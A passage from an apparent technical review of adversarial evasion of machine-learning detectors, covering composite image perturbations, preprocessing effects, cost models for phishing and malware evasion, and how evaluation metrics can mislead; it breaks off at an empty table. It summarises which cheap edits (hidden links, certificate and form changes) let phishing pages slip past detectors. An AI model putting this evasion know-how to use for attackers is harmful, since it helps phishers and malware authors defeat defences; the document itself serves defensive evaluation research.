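The next table shows robust accuracy (%) on ImageNet as Hsiung and colleagues added components. The "five changes" are hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast.

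| Training | No attack | Noise alone | Hue alone | Hue and saturation | Five changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Against noise | 62.4 | 33.5 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Against composite attacks | 60.0 | 25.2 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

The full attack on the standard network has the same problem as the phishing study's headline result. Hsiung and colleagues describe a dramatic fall to zero once a combination includes noise, but noise alone also causes a fall to zero.

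The five changes without noise are a better test, because none of them alone brings accuracy close to zero. For the standard network, the predicted combined accuracy from the separate results is 28.2 per cent on the additive scale, 37.3 under independence and 24.6 on the log-odds scale. The observed 21.1 per cent is below all three. For the noise-trained network, the observed 9.0 per cent is below the independence and log-odds predictions (22.4 and 14.8) but above the additive one (7.4). Some of the extra drop in accuracy may come from the choice of order rather than from interaction between the changes, since the composite attack can try several orders on each image and keep the first that works.

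Training against noise also lowered the network's accuracy under the five changes, from 21.1 to 9.0 per cent. Hsiung and colleagues' remedy, generalised adversarial training, was to train a noise-resistant network further on images altered by the composite attack. This raised accuracy from 9.0 to 38.9 per cent under the five changes and from 2.8 to 11.8 per cent under all six. But accuracy under noise alone fell from 33.5 to 25.2 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.4 percentage points.

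On CIFAR-10, the same training raised accuracy under the full attack from 3.7 to 21.8 per cent with learned orders and to 18.8 per cent with random ones. Searching for damaging strengths seems to matter more than the order. Hsiung and colleagues also continued the adversarial training of a larger network, which already resisted noise, on images altered with random strengths and orders. Its accuracy under the full attack was 9.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a network of the same design trained on optimised composites in random order.

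A defender cannot infer resistance to composite attacks from tests with a single type of perturbation. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) took the ten models ranked most resistant to noise on a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard and ranked them again under composite attacks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.38 when the attacks combined all six types of perturbation and 0.16 when they combined the five other than noise. One model on *CARBEN*'s own leaderboard kept 66.1 per cent accuracy under a strong noise attack but 4.9 per cent under the full composite attack.

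### Three kinds of attacker

The composite attack applies every component at up to its full limit. Other studies give the attacker less freedom, and so reach different conclusions about whether combining helps. The attacker may

- choose one type of perturbation for each image,
- split one budget between the types, or
- use each type at its full budget.

Suppose noise lowers the correct label's score by 10 points at full strength and by 5 at half strength. A full rotation also lowers it by 10, but rotating by half the angle lowers it by 8, because even a small turn moves important features out of place. An attacker who can use only one perturbation lowers the score by at most 10. If the effects add, splitting the budget equally between the two lowers it by 13, and using both in full lowers it by 20.

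Tramèr and Boneh found this pattern in networks trained against the more damaging of two perturbation types for each image. Accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent when the attacker could split a budget between noise and rotation (with small shifts) instead of choosing one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. With two kinds of noise on CIFAR10, it fell only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. They treat this last result as no real gain for the attacker, in line with their proof for linear classifiers, but a three-point difference on 1,000 test images could still reflect a small gain.

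The full-budget attacker did far more damage in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. That study tried 300 combinations of rotation and shift on each image, kept the most damaging one, and then optimised noise on the result. The table gives the accuracies of three networks on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Trained against | No attack | Noise | Rotation | Attacker chooses | Both in full |
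|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| The worse of noise and rotation | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| A random mix of noise, rotation and both | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

On the second network, an attacker who could choose between the two types of perturbation gained less than one percentage point over noise alone, while one who used both in full gained 36 points. An evaluator who tested only the first attacker would conclude that adding a second type hardly matters. Using both in full gave a result of 14.3 per cent, far below all three predictions, the lowest of which, made on the log-odds scale, was 38.8 per cent.

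These figures also show compounding in the strictest sense. The second network withstood both noise alone and rotation alone on 49.9 per cent of the images, but the combination on only 14.3 per cent, so the attack needed both perturbations to succeed on at least 35.6 per cent. This network was trained on noisy images and rotated images, but none that were both. The third network's training added such images, which cut that minimum to about 14 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy against an attacker who chooses between noise and rotation.

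The defence may need a nonlinear model. The same study proves that, in a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier can do better than guessing against both perturbations at full strength, even though a linear classifier can correctly label more than 99 per cent of unaltered examples.

The most realistic budget depends on the object being perturbed. Changing a phishing page's address doesn't limit how much the phisher can change its HTML, so giving each perturbation its full budget is often reasonable. A shared budget makes more sense if visitors would notice the total amount of change, or if the question is whether combined perturbations still outperform single ones with the same total budget.

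### Adding perturbations made for different models

An attacker can also add together perturbations designed for different models. Their order hardly matters, because the sum is the same in any order, apart from the effects of clipping. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations against several networks that locate objects in photographs or label each pixel. They added these perturbations together and tested the sum on the same networks and on others not used to compute it. They concluded that the combined drop in accuracy was approximately the sum of the separate drops.

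Their tables broadly support this for unfamiliar networks. On one object-detection network, two patterns lowered the accuracy score by 4.1 and 5.9 points separately and by 12.5 together. In the four such two-pattern comparisons, the combined drop was 19 to 26 per cent larger than the sum of the separate drops. With four patterns, the combined drop was smaller than the sum (15.7 points compared with 19.4), but that test used only 110 images.

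The rule fails on networks that one pattern has already defeated. One network's score fell from 58.7 to 3.6 under its own pattern, and was 4.0 when a second pattern was added. The score was already too low for the second pattern to help, though that pattern could defeat a different network. Xie and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns of the combined patterns, which left almost no effect, so the extra noise alone cannot explain the result. They did not test whether a single pattern, enlarged to the size of the sum, would have worked as well.

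Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, found that the benefit of superimposing attacks depends heavily on the models. They attacked groups of 50 networks that vote on a label. Two superimposed attacks lowered the accuracy of an MNIST group from 100 to 66.3 per cent, and three lowered it to 22.2. A CIFAR10 group fell only from 90.0 to 85.9 per cent under two attacks, and from 95.0 to 88.9 under three. The tests started from only 30 and 20 images, and each MNIST network was trained on only 1,100 examples, which may have made that group unusually fragile.

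### Preprocessing can weaken or strengthen a perturbation

In most of these experiments, the model received the attacker's image almost unchanged. Deployed systems often crop, resize, round or compress an image first, which adds a step after the attacker's last one.

Rounding can by itself make two perturbations interact. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, two perturbations each add 0.3, and the system rounds to the nearest whole number. Either perturbation alone is lost, because 100.3 rounds to 100, but together they give 100.6, which rounds to 101. If the attacker saves the image between the two perturbations in a format that rounds pixel values, both are lost.

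Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who see only the final label and must learn by submitting many altered images. A single preprocessing step before the classifier made leading attacks up to seven times less effective. Most such steps map many different images to the same model input. For example, if the system crops the edges, queries that change only the edges are wasted.

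This protection lasts only while the attacker is unaware of the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues developed a way to identify it with a few hundred queries, then designed attacks around it. These worked as well against the whole pipeline as the original attacks had against the model alone. An evaluation that tests only unaware attackers may therefore overstate the protection that preprocessing provides.

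Attackers who prepare their images on a substitute model face a related problem. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) notes that earlier studies often fed such images straight into the target model or only resized them. The attacks were less successful with each target's usual preprocessing. This drop in success depends on where the attacker adds the perturbation, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also points out, because one added directly to the model's input bypasses any filter.

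Preprocessing defences do not work equally well for every model. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), all six preprocessing defences failed on two compact networks built for small devices, at every strength of a simple one-step noise attack. The study attributes differences in how well preprocessing works to network design rather than size. By contrast, Liang and Samavi added random noise to each input before the vote, which raised the MNIST group's accuracy from 66.3 to 94.1 per cent under two superimposed attacks, and from 22.2 to 72.2 per cent under three.

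Resizing can also amplify a perturbation. If a system shrinks a row of eight pixels to two by keeping every fourth pixel, an attacker who changes only those two pixels controls the model's entire input while leaving three-quarters of the row untouched. If the system instead averages each group of four, a change of 0.4 to one pixel changes the average by only 0.1. *Adversarial Preprocessing* traces image-scaling attacks to this relationship between how much a system shrinks an image and how it combines neighbouring pixels.

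Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, exploited weaknesses in scaling and in the classifier together. The attacker sees only the model's decisions and searches for a single perturbation that works against the scaling step, any defence attached to it, and the model. Most existing scaling defences failed against this attack, probably because a defence built to stop someone hiding a whole second picture can still let through the much smaller change needed to fool a classifier. Gao and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service, where the attacker could not change the preprocessing or the model.

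## What does a combined attack cost?

Most of the image studies limited how much attackers could alter a picture. Phishers and malware authors face other limits, such as the time an edit takes, the difficulty of breaking into a detector, and the risk that an altered page no longer deceives anyone. Adding a second perturbation makes sense for them only if the gain outweighs the extra effort and risk. A combined attack may also beat its best single perturbation only because the attacker put more effort into it.

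### Six measures of cost

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Distance between the original and altered features | Which features are hard to change, and in which direction |
| Features changed | Number of altered features | Differences in difficulty, and edits that alter many features at once |
| Queries | Versions submitted to the detector | All work done without querying, including break-ins |
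| Access | How deep in the pipeline the attacker must write | The work that remains after getting in |
| Human effort | Time and skill | Money, computing and the risk of being caught |
| Lost function or credibility | How much worse the altered object serves the attacker | The price of making the alteration |

Attacks on images are usually measured by the size of the change, because a small change is hard to see. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) shows why size suits other data poorly. Suppose a fraud detector reads the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. There is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but switching between them costs the fraudster a definite amount of money. Distance also treats increases and decreases alike, but removing a signature from malware is much easier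 than adding one from Microsoft, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out. Researchers still use distance for such data. For example, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) allows the attacker a distance of 0.5 and trains its defence against a distance of 0.3.

Counting the features an attacker changes is a simpler measure. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors that use up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no features. The organisers admitted only detectors with an FPR of 1 per cent or less, and ranked them by their TPR after an attacker had changed up to 100 of these features.

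Counting the features an attacker must forge can badly misstate the effort a combined attack takes. In the encrypted-traffic study, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues report that using both views of a connection raises the attacker's "effort" from forging 15 features to forging 54. Their own description of the attacker shows that the count does not measure effort. Changing the handshake features takes minutes of work on configuration files, while changing the flow features reduces the attacker's speed, bandwidth and stability for as long as the channel runs. One timing setting can also shift many flow features together. The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. If 15 of the 54 features belong to the handshake, the other 39 belong to the flow, so an attacker who already had to defeat a flow-only detector would go from 39 to 54.

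Query counts have a similar weakness, because some queries are riskier than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that a query flagged by the detector may get the attacker's account slowed or suspended. They redesigned existing attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some of the new versions needed far more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries would alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that unflagged queries have a cost too.

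None of this helps measure what the attacks in Yuan and colleagues' phishing study require of an attacker. All 12 first-round attacks use no queries, so the query count would be zero for both a few hidden links and a break-in. Yuan and colleagues suggest that future work measure human effort instead, but don't say how.

### What access buys

Yuan and colleagues rank website-space perturbations as far easier than preprocessing-space ones, which are in turn easier than ML-space ones, based on what the attacker must do first. A simple edit to the page takes about a dozen lines of elementary code and a rough idea of how detectors work. A better-informed edit takes little more code, but the attacker has to learn the feature extractor's cut-off values, through an insider or many queries. Tampering with preprocessing requires a break-in. ML-space perturbations, which alter the model's input, require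 a deeper break-in, into a part of the system that the defender has probably tailored to one organisation.

This ranking doesn't include amounts, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether preprocessing access costs five times as much as a page edit or five thousand times. It does show that access costs should not simply be added up, because the deepest access already covers the shallower layers. Yuan and colleagues call multi-space attacks trivial for an attacker with the deepest access.

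They also found that costly combinations were often weak. Their pairs of preprocessing and model-input edits are poor evidence for this because one of the two edits probably did nothing, but results from the first round support it. On Zenodo, the neural network that used all features had a TPR of 0.83 against well-informed edits to the page's address and HTML. When the attacker instead tampered with both groups of features during preprocessing, the TPR was 0.99, higher than with no attack.

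The results were more mixed for the random forest with all features on δPhish. Its TPR was 0.77 under simple page edits, 0.86 under tampering in preprocessing and 0.00 under tampering with both feature groups at the model's input. The intruders in these experiments did not know the model and had to guess which values would help them. Access gave them more ways to change the features, but their changes did not always evade detection better than simple page edits.

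### The cheapest way past a linear classifier

An early model that gives each feature its own price comes from Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, who studied spam filters. Their attacker starts from a preferred object x*, such as the email that makes the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. A spammer would lose more by deleting the product's name than by deleting most other words, so aᵢ is higher for that feature. The cost a(x) therefore includes lost function or credibility, which a plain distance ignores. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all objects that the classifier labels benign.

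For a linear classifier with continuous features, Lowd and Meek show that the attacker needs to change only one feature. Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold. Changing feature A by one unit lowers the score by 3 points and costs 1, while changing feature B by one unit lowers it by 4 points and costs 2. Evading through A alone costs 2, and through B alone 3. If each feature supplies half of the reduction, the cost is 2.5. Shifting any of the reduction from A to B raises the total, because A lowers the score by 3 points per unit of cost and B by only 2.

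Stacking therefore has no advantage in this setting, which agrees with the result that mixing two kinds of noise under a shared budget does not help against a linear classifier. This conclusion depends on the attacker being able to keep changing the best feature, with each change using the same amount of the budget. Many features of pages and programs are either present or absent, so they can be changed only once. Changing the best one may not be enough to bring the score to the threshold, and the attacker then has to change a second.

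### A price list for phishing features

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a public collection of 11,055 websites. Each site has 30 features, each with a value of −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of a legitimate site). The attacker may only raise values, which represents removing suspicious signs. The paper measures the cost of a change by the time it takes, with one unit for something the phisher can do within a day and four for something that takes several weeks.

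| Feature group | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface (links, forms, certificate) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Hours to days |
| Semi-domain (registration length, search indexing) | 3 | 3 | 6 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure (domain age, traffic, reputation) | 4 | 4 | 8 | Weeks to months |

A second, strict schedule forbids raising an infrastructure feature to +1, on the grounds that most phishing campaigns end within three days, long before a new domain could acquire a history.

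For each phishing site that a model detected, Allagan and colleagues computed the minimal evasion cost, the smallest total cost of changes that make the model call the site legitimate. Their search always extends the lowest-cost set of changes found so far and stops at the first set that evades the model, so it finds the minimum up to a budget of 18. They plotted the results as survival curves, where S(B) is the share of detected sites whose minimal evasion cost is above B, so that a phisher with budget B cannot get them past the model.

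They tested logistic regression and three models that each combine many decision trees: a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. With no attack, the models' accuracy on all features ranged from 0.927 to 0.965. The median evasion cost was 2 for all four. In the exact curves for three of the models, 22 to 28 per cent of sites survived a budget of 2, and 2 or 3 per cent survived a budget of 4.

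| Features | Schedule | Median cost | Sites with no evasion | Share of edits on the top three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Base | 2 | 0% | 82–96% |
| All 30 | Strict | 2 | 0% | 78–98% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | Base | 2 | 0% | 97–100% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | Strict | 2 | 0–19% | 98–100% |
| Seven, surface only | Base | 1 | 0% | 88–100% |

The last column is Allagan and colleagues' concentration index, the share of all edits in the lowest-cost evasions that fell on the three most edited features. They sometimes describe it as a share of evasions, which is a different quantity. For one of the boosted-tree models, the three features were the destinations of the page's links, the state of its certificate and the handling of its forms, all surface features.

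This search could combine any of the 30 features, yet for most sites it needed at most two one-step changes to surface features. It rarely used the higher-cost feature groups. Some of the evasions with a cost of 2 must combine two edits, and others must raise a single feature by two steps, but the published figures do not separate them.

The strict schedule made no difference to detectors with all 30 features, because it blocks only high-cost changes and the low-cost ones were enough. It did matter for the eight-feature detectors, where nearly every evasion relied on one low-cost change, to the certificate. If the certificate already looked legitimate, the phisher had no low-cost change left, and the strict schedule blocked the high-cost alternative. Between 17 and 19 per cent of sites then had no evasion within the budget against the three tree-based models. The median did not change, because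 Allagan and colleagues calculate it only over sites that can evade, and disguising those sites cost no more than before. The smaller feature set also lowered accuracy on unaltered sites to between 0.87 and 0.90.

Raising the cost of low-cost changes has a more direct effect. When the researchers doubled the cost of every surface edit, the median attack cost doubled to 4. When they raised only the cost of changing the certificate, the median rose to 3 for the eight-feature detector but stayed at 2 for the detector with all features, because the phisher could switch to another surface edit.

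Allagan and colleagues conclude that feature prices, not the choice of model, determine robustness. Their theorem gives this conclusion only limited support. It states that if some share of sites can evade a classifier with one change at the lowest price, then at least that share has a minimal evasion cost no higher than that price. But the share depends on the classifier, and another model might reduce it by giving cheap features less weight. The choice of model did matter in the strict eight-feature test, where every site could evade the logistic regression.

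They also report averages that their stated formula cannot produce. The formula averages each survival curve over budgets up to 18, and the reported values for the surface-only detectors are 0.042 to 0.049. Every detected site survives a budget of zero, which alone contributes 1/18, or 0.056, to the average. The medians are safer to use.

The costs are judgements about an old set of features, and the search edits feature vectors without the side effects of editing a real page. The search also assumes that the phisher can see the verdict after each attempt. Limiting a simpler search to 50 queries raised survival at a budget of 2 by at most eight percentage points, but the phisher whom Yuan and colleagues consider realistic cannot make any queries.

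### Making evasion more expensive

A defender can use the same kind of estimate, of how hard each feature is to change, in training. Chen and colleagues use this difficulty to set separate limits on how far an attacker could raise or lower each feature. A decision tree normally picks the cut-off that best separates malicious from benign examples. Their method finds the examples an attacker could push across a proposed cut-off, assumes they land on whichever side makes the separation worst, and then picks the cut-off that still works best. This makes the tree less likely to use features that are easy to change.

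The researchers tested this on malicious links that spammers had posted on Twitter, training 19 models with different assumptions about the attacker's costs. The best model raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of an ordinarily trained model. It was also more accurate, with fewer false positives, than a model hardened against changes of equal size in every feature. The attacker knew the whole model and could compute the cheapest evasion exactly, so a weak search does not explain the gain. The gain does depend on the costs the researchers assumed. Assuming that attackers could change features over larger ranges generally reduced accuracy and raised false positives, without always making the model harder to evade.

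Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on an attacker's costs, not exact figures, because a detector that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. If two edits in a combined attack share work, the sum of their separate costs is more than the pair costs, so that sum is not a lower bound.

### Pricing a stack

A cost formula for two perturbations on N samples needs to separate what the attacker pays once from what they pay every time:

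C(N) = A + N(c₁ + c₂ + k)

A is the one-off cost of access and preparation, c₁ and c₂ are the per-sample costs of the two edits, and k is an interaction term. k is negative if the edits share work, for example when both require the attacker to rebuild the same file, and positive if they conflict and the attacker has to repair the damage. Some combinations are impossible. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, elShehaby and Matrawy note that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between its packets in both directions. A pair of edits can interact in cost without interacting in detection rates, or the reverse.

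The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. A detector has a TPR of 0.95. Editing a page costs 1 and lowers the TPR to 0.80. Access to preprocessing costs 20, after which tampering is free and lowers the TPR to 0.60. With k at zero, combining both costs 21 for one page and lowers the TPR to 0.50. "Extra misses" are the additional pages the detector is expected to miss because of the attack.

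| Attack | Cost, 1 page | Extra misses per unit of cost | Cost, 1,000 pages | Extra misses per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page edit | 1 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| Preprocessing | 20 | 0.018 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Both | 21 | 0.021 | 1,020 | 0.44 |

For a single page, the page edit gives by far the best return and preprocessing access the worst. Over 1,000 pages, access costs only 0.02 per page, so preprocessing gives the best return and the page edit the worst. Access overtakes the page edit at the ninth page, and the stack overtakes the page edit after the tenth.

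The ranking reverses only if the page edit has a cost for every page. If the phisher writes one script that edits all 1,000 pages, the edit's total cost may stay near 1, and the original ranking then returns. Yuan and colleagues describe their cheap edits as automatic and almost instant, which is closer to the single-script case. An evaluator therefore has to state which costs recur as well as how large they are.

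A profit-seeking attacker maximises an attack's gain minus its cost, which Kireev and colleagues define as its utility, rather than its return per unit of cost. In the 1,000-page example, adding the page edit to preprocessing access produces 100 more misses for another 1,000 units. If each missed page is worth 20 units to the phisher, the stack earns 7,980 and preprocessing alone earns 6,980, even though the stack's return per unit of cost is much lower. If a missed page is worth 5, preprocessing alone earns more, at 1,730 against 1,230. A stack that isn't worth using for mass phishing could therefore be worth using against a valuable target.

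### Comparing attacks at the same budget

The stack costs 21 units and the page edit costs 1, so it is fairer to compare the stack with the best single-layer attack that costs 21. Suppose the phisher could make more page edits, each costing 1 and cutting the TPR by the same proportion as the first. Four edits in total would bring the TPR to 0.48, slightly below what the stack achieves, for less than a fifth of the cost. Later edits may overlap with earlier ones and reduce detection less, so the evaluator has to test them.

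The single-stage attack that the combined attack has to beat also changes with the size of the campaign. Over 1,000 pages, the combined attack takes 1,020 units. A phisher who used them all on page edits could make barely more than one edit per page. An intruder who used them all on preprocessing would have 1,000 units left after getting in, enough to learn which features matter and tamper with them more skilfully. For a campaign of this size, the combined attack would therefore have to beat the attack on preprocessing alone.

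None of the phishing or malware experiments on stacking compared a stack with a single-layer attack under explicit, equal budgets. In the nearest equivalent, which held the number of generator runs constant, two runs of Gym-malware evaded antivirus products more often than any pair of different generators. Without an equal-budget comparison, a stack's extra success may only reflect a larger budget.

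### Likely attackers or the worst case?

Researchers disagree about which budgets are worth testing. Yuan and colleagues favour cheap attacks, because phishing is a low-cost business in which most attempts fail. An evasion lasts only until someone reports the page to a blocklist, and the visitor still has to type in a password, so few phishers would break into a detector to achieve one. They argue that a cheap edit that lowers the detection rate by one percentage point matters more, because phishers create thousands of pages every day. They add that earlier research has shown that attackers with full knowledge can defeat most systems, so showing it again teaches little.

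The same view is common in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese et al. that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. The paper describes simple, blind changes as the most practical attacks, and most defences against gradient attacks as expensive with little benefit.

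One reason to test strong attackers is that when a restricted attacker fails, it is unclear whether the model is robust or the search was poor. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that a defender who hardens a model has full access to it and should use the strongest realistic attack available. They trained Android malware detectors against two attacks that had full access. Training against their own stronger attack kept the success rate of both below 17 per cent, while training against the older one left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the stronger attack. The protection weakened when the attacker could make kinds of modification that the defender had not trained on.

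Attackers can also succeed without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. The attack by McFadden and colleagues uses only the target's verdicts, and it succeeded on 78.8 per cent of samples on average across seven detectors. It learns on a substitute model which changes to make and when to query, then reuses that knowledge on new samples and new detectors. The training is done only once, and after one skilled group builds such a tool, others who obtain it can use it with little effort.

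The lack of evidence for sophisticated attacks is therefore a good reason to start by testing attacks that need few resources, but it doesn't show that sophisticated ones will always need many. Unlimited access is not a useful worst case for testing stacked attacks, because an attacker who had it could overwrite the verdict. Testing at several stated budgets is more useful, because stacking may be pointless at a phisher's budget but worthwhile at an intruder's.

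## Which metric should be reported: true-positive rate, confidence drop or decision flips?

At any budget, how strong an attack looks depends on the metric. The phishing study reports true-positive rates for its own detectors and average scores for the competition detectors, while the studies of malware generators report attack success rates. These metrics can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

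Suppose an evaluator runs N malicious samples through a detector before and after an attack, with the threshold fixed. The detector catches D samples before the attack and misses b of those afterwards. It also catches c samples afterwards that it missed before.

| Metric | Formula | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR under attack | (D − b + c) / N | Share of malicious samples still caught | Depends on the threshold; opposite flips cancel out |
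| Miss rate under attack | 1 − TPR | Share of malicious samples that get through | Includes samples missed without any attack |
| Attack success rate | b / D | Share of detected samples that the attack hides | Leaves out earlier misses and newly caught samples |
| Decision flips | b + c (gross), b − c (net) | Number of verdicts that changed | Leaves out samples that came close to flipping |
| Confidence drop | Average of score before minus score after | How far the attack moves the scores | Ignores the threshold; depends on the model's scale |

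With N = 1,000, D = 900, b = 200 and c = 50, the attack lowers the TPR from 0.90 to 0.75. The miss rate is then 25 per cent and the attack success rate is 22 per cent. There are 250 gross flips and a net change of 150. An author could call any of these last four figures the attack's "evasion rate".

The confidence drop can diverge much further from the other two metrics. For example, suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.5 and scores ten phishing pages at 0.95 each. Attack A lowers every score to 0.55, a mean drop of 0.40, but the detector still flags all ten pages. Attack B is applied to ten pages, six scoring 0.95 and four scoring 0.55. It lowers the four to 0.45 and leaves the other six unchanged. The mean drop is only 0.04, but four pages now evade detection.

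On attack B's ten pages, an attack that lowered the six high scores to 0.55 would have a mean drop of 0.24 and still flip no decisions, so the difference in starting scores does not explain the reversal. The threshold matters more. At a threshold of 0.6, attack A hides all ten pages and attack B hides none, because the detector was already missing the four pages that attack B changes.

Attack B is more dangerous to a defender whose threshold is 0.5. But attack A leaves every page's score only 0.05 above that threshold, so a weak second edit could push it below.

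### A large drop with few flips

Yuan and colleagues found this gap when they first tried the eight competition detectors. Entrants could submit a page repeatedly and use the returned scores to improve it, but the researchers didn't use the scores. They added a fixed set of invisible links from their own experiments to all ten competition pages.

Confidence fell by 3.4 per cent on average over all pages and detectors, and by 17.5 per cent on the two detectors that reacted most. On those two, the decision flipped, with confidence falling below 0.5, in only three of 20 combinations of page and detector. Page 3 fell from 0.90 to 0.43 on both detectors, and page 6 fell from 0.90 to 0.49 on one of them.

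The overall average drop of 3.4 per cent describes neither the two sensitive detectors nor the other six. If the overall average and the average for the two sensitive detectors use the same unit, those two account for more than the entire overall drop, so the other six must have become about 1.3 per cent *more* confident on average.

A small drop in confidence can flip the decision when a page starts near the threshold. In a variant of the test with different link text, page 4's score on another detector fell from 0.68 to 0.46. That drop was less than half the size of page 3's, but it also flipped the decision.

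A published average and standard deviation can sometimes prove that verdicts changed. On one competition detector, m2, removing a page's forms lowered the average score from 0.90 to 0.61 (standard deviation 0.39), and adding small images lowered it to 0.65 (standard deviation 0.19). If ten scores average 0.61 and all lie between 0.5 and 1, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.22. Form removal must therefore have pushed at least two pages below 0.5. The added images may not have flipped any verdicts, a difference that the averages alone don't show.

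### Hidden by the attack, or missed all along?

Malware research uses two definitions of "evasion." *More Is Never Less* (2026), on Android malware detection, and *PhantomCall* (2026), which tests an attack on Windows malware detectors, both report the share of *detected* malware that an attack causes the detector to classify as benign. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova et al., 2026) divides by all the malware in the test set, so its "untargeted evasion rate" is a plain miss rate.

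Their control condition shows how much this matters. They added import entries to malicious programs, choosing them either with a trained model or, as the control, at random. Random additions had almost no effect. The evasion rate was 12.8 per cent with 20 of them, but the detector already missed about 12.5 per cent of the unmodified malware. With 15 random additions, it caught very slightly more malware than with none.

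Counting files that the detector already missed inflates the evasion rate most for weak attacks. With five additions chosen by the model, the evasion rate was 25.1 per cent, but it was already half that before the attack. Assuming no missed file became detectable, the attack success rate was about 14 per cent. With 20 additions, the evasion rate was 70 per cent and the attack success rate was 66 per cent. If a combined attack evades detection only slightly more often than a weak edit alone, a baseline like this could easily hide the difference.

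Attack success rates can also mislead, because the denominator is the number of samples the detector caught before the attack, which differs between detectors. Suppose one detector catches 900 of 1,000 phishing pages and an attack hides 300 of them. Another catches 400 and the same attack hides 40. The success rate is 33 per cent against the first detector and 10 per cent against the second, yet the first still catches 600 pages and the second only 360. *PhantomCall* avoided part of this problem in its tests of retrained detectors by computing success only on files that both the original and the retrained version detected.

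The choice of test samples can have a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues attacked only pages that their best detector had caught, which favours pages that are easier to detect. On δPhish, the random forest that used only address features had a TPR of 0.45 on the full test set and 0.56 on the selected pages.

That detector also shows why flips should be counted in both directions. Replacing each page's address with a shortened one raised its TPR from 0.56 to 0.84, so at least 28 pages in 100, averaged over the retrained models, went from missed to caught. Others may have gone from caught to missed. An attack success rate counts only this second group, so it could make the edit look useful to a phisher even though the detector caught more pages overall.

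### Why the false-positive rate must be fixed, and low

A detector that flags everything has a TPR of 1 under every attack. TPRs are therefore comparable only between detectors with similar false-positive rates, and these rates often differ. On Zenodo, the random forest with all features flagged 0.7 per cent of benign pages, while the neural network that used only HTML flagged 15.5 per cent. The published TPRs under attack cannot show which of the two would resist better if both were set to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

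In the encrypted-traffic study, detectors missed most malicious flows when their thresholds had to meet such a limit. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues combined the two views of a connection either by training one model on both (early fusion) or by averaging the outputs of separate models (late averaging). Late averaging had a slightly higher F1 on unaltered traffic, but at an FPR of 1 per cent it caught none of the malicious flows, while early fusion caught 13.2 per cent.

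The ranking reversed without any attack. At that threshold, an attack could not lower the averaged model's TPR because it was already effectively zero. An evaluator who tested only at the ordinary threshold would report a large drop in TPR under attack without seeing that the detector was already useless at the stricter threshold.

F1 hides this partly because it depends on how common malicious samples are in the test data. More than half of the flows in this study were malicious, but many flows came from the same connection between two machines, and only 4.2 per cent of connections were malicious. Flagging everything scored an F1 of 0.711 on the flows, but would score about 0.08 if only 4.2 per cent of samples were malicious. TPR and FPR do not change when an evaluator simply adds more benign samples of the same kind.

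Attack success rates depend on the FPR too. *PhantomCall* reports them at two FPR settings for three detectors: MalConv, which reads a program's raw bytes, and MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, which read graphs of its structure. The table compares the version of the attack that searches for effective changes with one that makes random changes. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Attack | Success at 0.1% FPR | Success at 1% FPR |
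|---|---|---|---|
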